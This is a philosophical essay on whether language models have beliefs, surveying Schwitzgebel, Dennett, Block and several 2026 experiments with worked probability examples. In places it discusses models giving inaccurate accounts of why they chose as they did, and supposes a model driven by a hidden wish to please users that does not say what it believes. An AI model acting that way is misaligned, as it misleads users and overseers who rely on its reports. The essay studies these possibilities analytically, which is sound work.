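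Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. A creature with a brain completely unlike a human's could be just as extraverted, and he argues that belief likewise doesn't depend on deep architecture. Suppose your friend Trina has an ordinary human mind, while Jordan has a very different one that produces the same behaviour, feelings and inferences. If we insisted that only Trina *believes* that the dungarees are hideous, we would soon need another, more useful word for what she and Jordan have in common. This argument is persuasive about everyday life, where we ask what people believe in order to know what they will do, feel and conclude. But the difference between Trina and Jordan might still matter to a scientist who wants to know when that pattern of behaviour, feelings and inferences will break down.

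Both views reject premise (2) of the argument against networks having beliefs, that inference needs sentence-like states, but they can keep premise (1), that explanations that appeal to beliefs depend on inference. For Schwitzgebel, the dispositions involved in having a belief include adopting further beliefs that follow from it. An interpretationist can explain why Anna took her umbrella only by crediting her with several beliefs that fit together.

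Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief also involves conscious experience. Since nobody knows whether AI systems will have any, he uses "belief*" for a version of belief that doesn't require it. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that P if it consistently says P when asked, rarely denies P or anything that obviously follows from it, commonly draws those consequences when they are relevant to what it is writing, and doesn't waver without new evidence. In March 2025 he thought that models came close to having beliefs* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, told him that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, and a few lines later that it was cobalt. GPT-6 Astra, which can find an element by counting the letters in an inventor's surname, would probably not make this mistake.

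Cummins doubts that the chess program believed anything about its queen. If it contains an instruction to bring the queen out early, it executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it can't use the instruction as a premise or weigh evidence against it. If it has no such instruction, only some poor tactics for controlling the centre, good opponents exploit these tactics until the program can protect its knights only by moving its queen. In that case, Cummins says, bringing out the queen is the opponent's goal rather than the program's.

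The intentional stance can distinguish these cases if we look at enough situations. Against a beginner who never threatened its knights, the program with the poor tactics would not bring its queen out early, so a prediction based on the designer's remark would be wrong. A program that really thought queens should come out early would also expect its opponent's queen to come out early and prepare for it, which a program that merely executed the instruction might not do. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs only if doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. This condition excludes thermostats and would also exclude Evans's rat, which used its information about the food in only one way.

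### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a belief unifies a language model's answers in this way. In one part of the experiment, they gave models a patient's age, weight, medical history and other details, and asked sixteen questions that all depended on whether the patient had chronic kidney disease:

- Three asked how likely the disease was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges.
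- One asked whether to screen the patient, with no further guidance.
- Four said to screen if the probability was at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent.
- Four offered a bet that won 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise.
- Four said that missing the disease was 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

The last twelve questions present four decisions in three ways each. If the probability of disease is p, the 9-point bet breaks even when 9p = 1 − p, or p = 10 per cent. Someone who cares only about points should therefore accept the bet exactly when she would screen at a 10 per cent cut-off.

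Smolin and Wilder tested nine models this way, using 500 patients and two other domains. In one, a model read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the few who are secretly werewolves, and answered questions about whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the other, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

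If a model has a degree of belief about a patient, all sixteen answers should depend on it. Smolin and Wilder therefore gave each case one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, and required that a higher z always make "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, any set of answers would pass the test, because the digits of a single number could list all sixteen.

For the twelve matched questions, one version of their model comes to this:

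> odds of "yes" = c × (odds of z ÷ odds of the cut-off)ᵇ

The odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 25 per cent has odds of 1/3. The researchers estimate b and c from the model's answers about other cases. The model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as z passes the cut-off if b is large, and its answers are noisy if b is small.

Take b = 2 and c = 1, and suppose that a model would screen a certain patient at a cut-off of 20 per cent but not at 33.3 per cent. Will it accept the 9-point bet? To keep the sums short, let z be either 0.25 or 0.10, with equal probability before we see any answers. If z is 0.25, the odds of "yes" at the 20 per cent cut-off are (1/3 ÷ 1/4)² = 16/9, which is a probability of 0.640. The other entries come from the same formula:

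| | "Yes" at 20% | "No" at 33.3% | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0.25 | 0.640 | 0.692 | 0.443 |
| z = 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.953 | 0.157 |

The two answers fit 0.25 better, and its probability rises from a half to 0.443 / (0.443 + 0.157) ≈ 0.74. The bet has a cut-off of 10 per cent. The formula gives a probability of 0.9 that the model accepts it if z is 0.25, and 0.5 if z is 0.10. The prediction is therefore

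> 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.5 ≈ 0.80.

So we expect the model to take the bet, although we have seen it answer only questions about screening. The real calculation allows every value of z and uses more answers.

### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder used each model's three answers about likelihood to predict its thirteen decisions, then used the decisions to predict the answers. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains. Weak models scored much lower, and predictability rose roughly in line with general ability. Giving each case a second hidden number made almost no difference.

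The strong models also stayed predictable in new settings. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of three ways of presenting a decision and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with three domains, and then did both at once. The predictions ranked cases almost perfectly for the most capable models but became much less accurate for weaker ones. This is better evidence of belief than the first result, because a statistician could learn the link between two kinds of question from many examples, but someone who knows what a person believes can predict her response to a kind of question she has never faced.

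Weak models also responded to how the researchers presented a decision. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to screen a patient, even when the two decisions had the same cut-off. In the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, these effects had largely disappeared. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models have degrees of belief, but do not hold them directly as probabilities. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

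However, a calculator that added up a patient's risk factors and compared the total with a cut-off would also pass this test. Its answers would be perfectly unified, but nobody would think it had beliefs. Dennett could reply that the calculator is easy to predict from the design stance, so crediting it with beliefs adds nothing. A language model is not easy to predict this way, because it uses the same weights to answer questions about kidneys, werewolves and survey experiments. The case for belief therefore depends on the model's range as well as on how well one number predicts its answers.

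All the questions about a case also concern whether the patient has a particular disease. To answer them, a model has to combine what it believes with a goal, as Anna combined her belief about staying dry with her desire to do so. It never has to combine two beliefs into a third, as she did with rain and umbrellas. Smolin and Wilder could test whether a model does this by adding questions about something that follows from the disease. For instance, kidney disease is a chronic illness, so a model should be at least as confident that the patient has a chronic illness as that he has kidney disease.

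### Predictable choices and unreliable reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons that models gave for their choices with the reasons their choices suggested. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and named the rating that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each rating, then used those weights to predict its choices in 100 others.

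Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, which counts 2 in its favour. Drug B is two levels better on safety, which counts 3 in its favour. If the drugs are otherwise equal, we predict that the model will choose B and that safety will drive the choice.

Across drugs, public policies and software, the predictions matched 80.4 per cent of the models' choices. But the rating a model named as most important matched the one the weights identified only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some mismatches were close calls between two ratings. In others, the models seem to have been wrong about which rating mattered most. Freedman and Toni tested 314 mismatches by removing ratings from the prompt. Removing the rating the weights identified changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in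 only 36.0 per cent.

Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", borrowing from Schwitzgebel. But the weights look to me as much like desires as beliefs, since a model could favour safety either because it expects safer drugs to work out better or because it cares more about safety.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also evidence against only one kind of belief, a model's beliefs about its own reasons. A model can be wrong about why it chose a drug and still believe the drug is safe, just as people often misjudge why they preferred one flat to another. Freedman and Toni tested fairly small models, so stronger ones may report their reasons more accurately.

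### Answers that change with the wording

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think unstable behavior may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight rewording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing a goal based on a stable view of the world. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The other is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes.

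Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that strong models are less unstable than this worry assumes, at least when nobody is trying to mislead them. Lederman and Mahowald add that a model can be somewhat inconsistent and still have beliefs. Suppose a model invents the claim that a professor called Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing that belief to the model may still help us predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If its answers to further questions about Lu were wildly inconsistent, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would not explain them. If this happened with every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that the model had no beliefs.

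They also give a more unusual argument for attributing attitudes to models. A model asked to tell the story of a historical figure under an invented name might call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". The new name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it, and no human had that intention. So either the model had it or the theory needs revising. This somewhat supports the view that models have intentions, but a critic could deny that the name refers to anyone until a reader interprets it as referring to Robespierre.

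### Many beliefs fit the same choice

Suppose a model recommends screening a patient without giving any numbers. It may think that the chance of disease is 20 per cent and that a missed case is 8 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Or it may think that the chance is 5 per cent and that a missed case is 38 times as bad. To compare the expected costs, we multiply the odds of disease by the badness of missing it:

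> 20 per cent: 1/4 × 8 = 2
> 5 per cent: 1/19 × 38 = 2

Either way, the average loss from not screening is twice that from screening, so we can't infer from the recommendation which belief the model has. Wilder points out in a blog post that we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires.

Smolin and Wilder reduce the problem by stating the payoffs. If a model accepts a 9-point bet but refuses a 4-point one, its degree of belief should be between 10 and 20 per cent, provided it cares only about the points. A model that also disliked betting would behave like one with a lower degree of belief. They also set the scale of z by assuming that the probabilities a model reports match its beliefs on average. If a model always reported odds a third as high as those it believed, z would predict its choices just as well, but its cut-offs would all seem too low. The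 strongest model's cut-offs were close to the ones in its instructions, so the simplest explanation is that it reports what it believes.

Dennett and Davidson accept that two interpretations may fit equally well, and that if they do, there is no fact about which is right. This seems tolerable when both interpretations give the same ranking of which patients are more likely to be ill and differ only in the numbers. It is more troubling if we explain every inconsistency by a hidden wish to please the user. Such a wish could fit almost any answer, so we would need to predict beforehand which answers each user would get.

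### A giant lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. If belief is only a pattern in behaviour, the machine seems to believe whatever an intelligent person would. But when it answers a question about umbrellas, it does no reasoning about rain, because its programmers did all the reasoning in advance.

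Lederman and Mahowald discuss a real program, the early chatbot ELIZA, which they treat as a lookup table. They argue that it had no beliefs even if it fooled someone for an hour, because treating it as a table predicted its mistakes better than treating it as having beliefs. This argument works for ELIZA but not for Block's machine, which makes no such mistakes. Knowing that Block's machine is a table wouldn't help us predict its next reply unless we could read the entry, whereas we could predict it well by taking the intentional stance.

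An interpretationist might reply that nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So in practice, anything that converses like a person must work out its replies in a way that needs far less storage. This makes it reasonable to guess that a believer uses inference, but it doesn't make inference part of what belief is. Schwitzgebel could deny that the machine has full beliefs if it has no experiences, though it would still have beliefs*.

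It seems better to require that some of the system's states help to produce others. In the table, changing the reply to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" would leave every other reply unchanged, and there would be no fact about which belief the machine had relied on, as there was for Clouseau. This requirement doesn't mean the states must be sentence-like, since Ruth's map would also meet it. Language models meet it at least sometimes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin.

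### Rationality as an assumption

When we use the intentional stance, we assume that a system is rational, and a perfectly rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Logical closure, which no person achieves, therefore returns as an ideal. If we applied this ideal literally, the intentional stance would be useless for predicting what David Lewis would do, because his beliefs about Princeton were inconsistent.

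Wilder accepts that people never fully meet such standards, but thinks we still need them. Without some idea of how beliefs, desires and actions should fit together, any behaviour would be compatible with any belief. But the standard can be modest. Smolin and Wilder's formula requires only that a higher degree of belief make "yes" more likely. It allows for noise and doesn't require a model to know any theorems.

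The formula does assume a little logic. It uses a single number for each case, so a z of 0.6 for disease leaves 0.4 for its absence, and it can't describe a model that is 60 per cent sure of both. None of the questions about kidney disease asked how likely the patient was *not* to have it, so a model with that fault could have gone unnoticed. An interpreter explaining more complicated behaviour would have to assume more logic, but only as much as the explanation used, as with Lewis's choice of seat on the train.

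### The network, the conversation or the persona

When a model gives different answers in two conversations, we have to decide whether one believer has contradicted itself or two believers disagree. Smolin and Wilder investigated this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without having to settle on a number. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it had written.

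They also tried to predict a model's answers after one piece of reasoning from its answers after another. This worked to some extent, though answers that followed the same reasoning were generally better evidence. So it makes sense to attribute to the network what all its conversations share, such as general knowledge about kidneys, and to a particular conversation the verdict reached there about a patient. A doctor who thought about the same patient on two different days might also reach two verdicts, and we wouldn't say that there were two doctors. But she can remember her first verdict and correct it, while two conversations can reach opposite verdicts at the same moment without either ever having access to the other.

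Wilder also raises the possibility that the believer is a persona, a character that the model adopts. Suppose a developer tells a model to answer as a doctor who believes kidney disease is rarer than most people think. Whenever it gets this instruction, the model might give low probabilities, refuse the bets and advise against screening, and a single low number would predict all of these answers. But an actor who played the doctor well would be just as predictable, and we wouldn't credit her with the doctor's beliefs. If she had herself tested for kidney disease after the performance, we could tell that she had been acting. Similarly, we could ask the model to drop the character and then offer it the same bets again. If it now accepted them, the low number would have described the role, and the network's own view of the patient would be the one it acted on after dropping the character.
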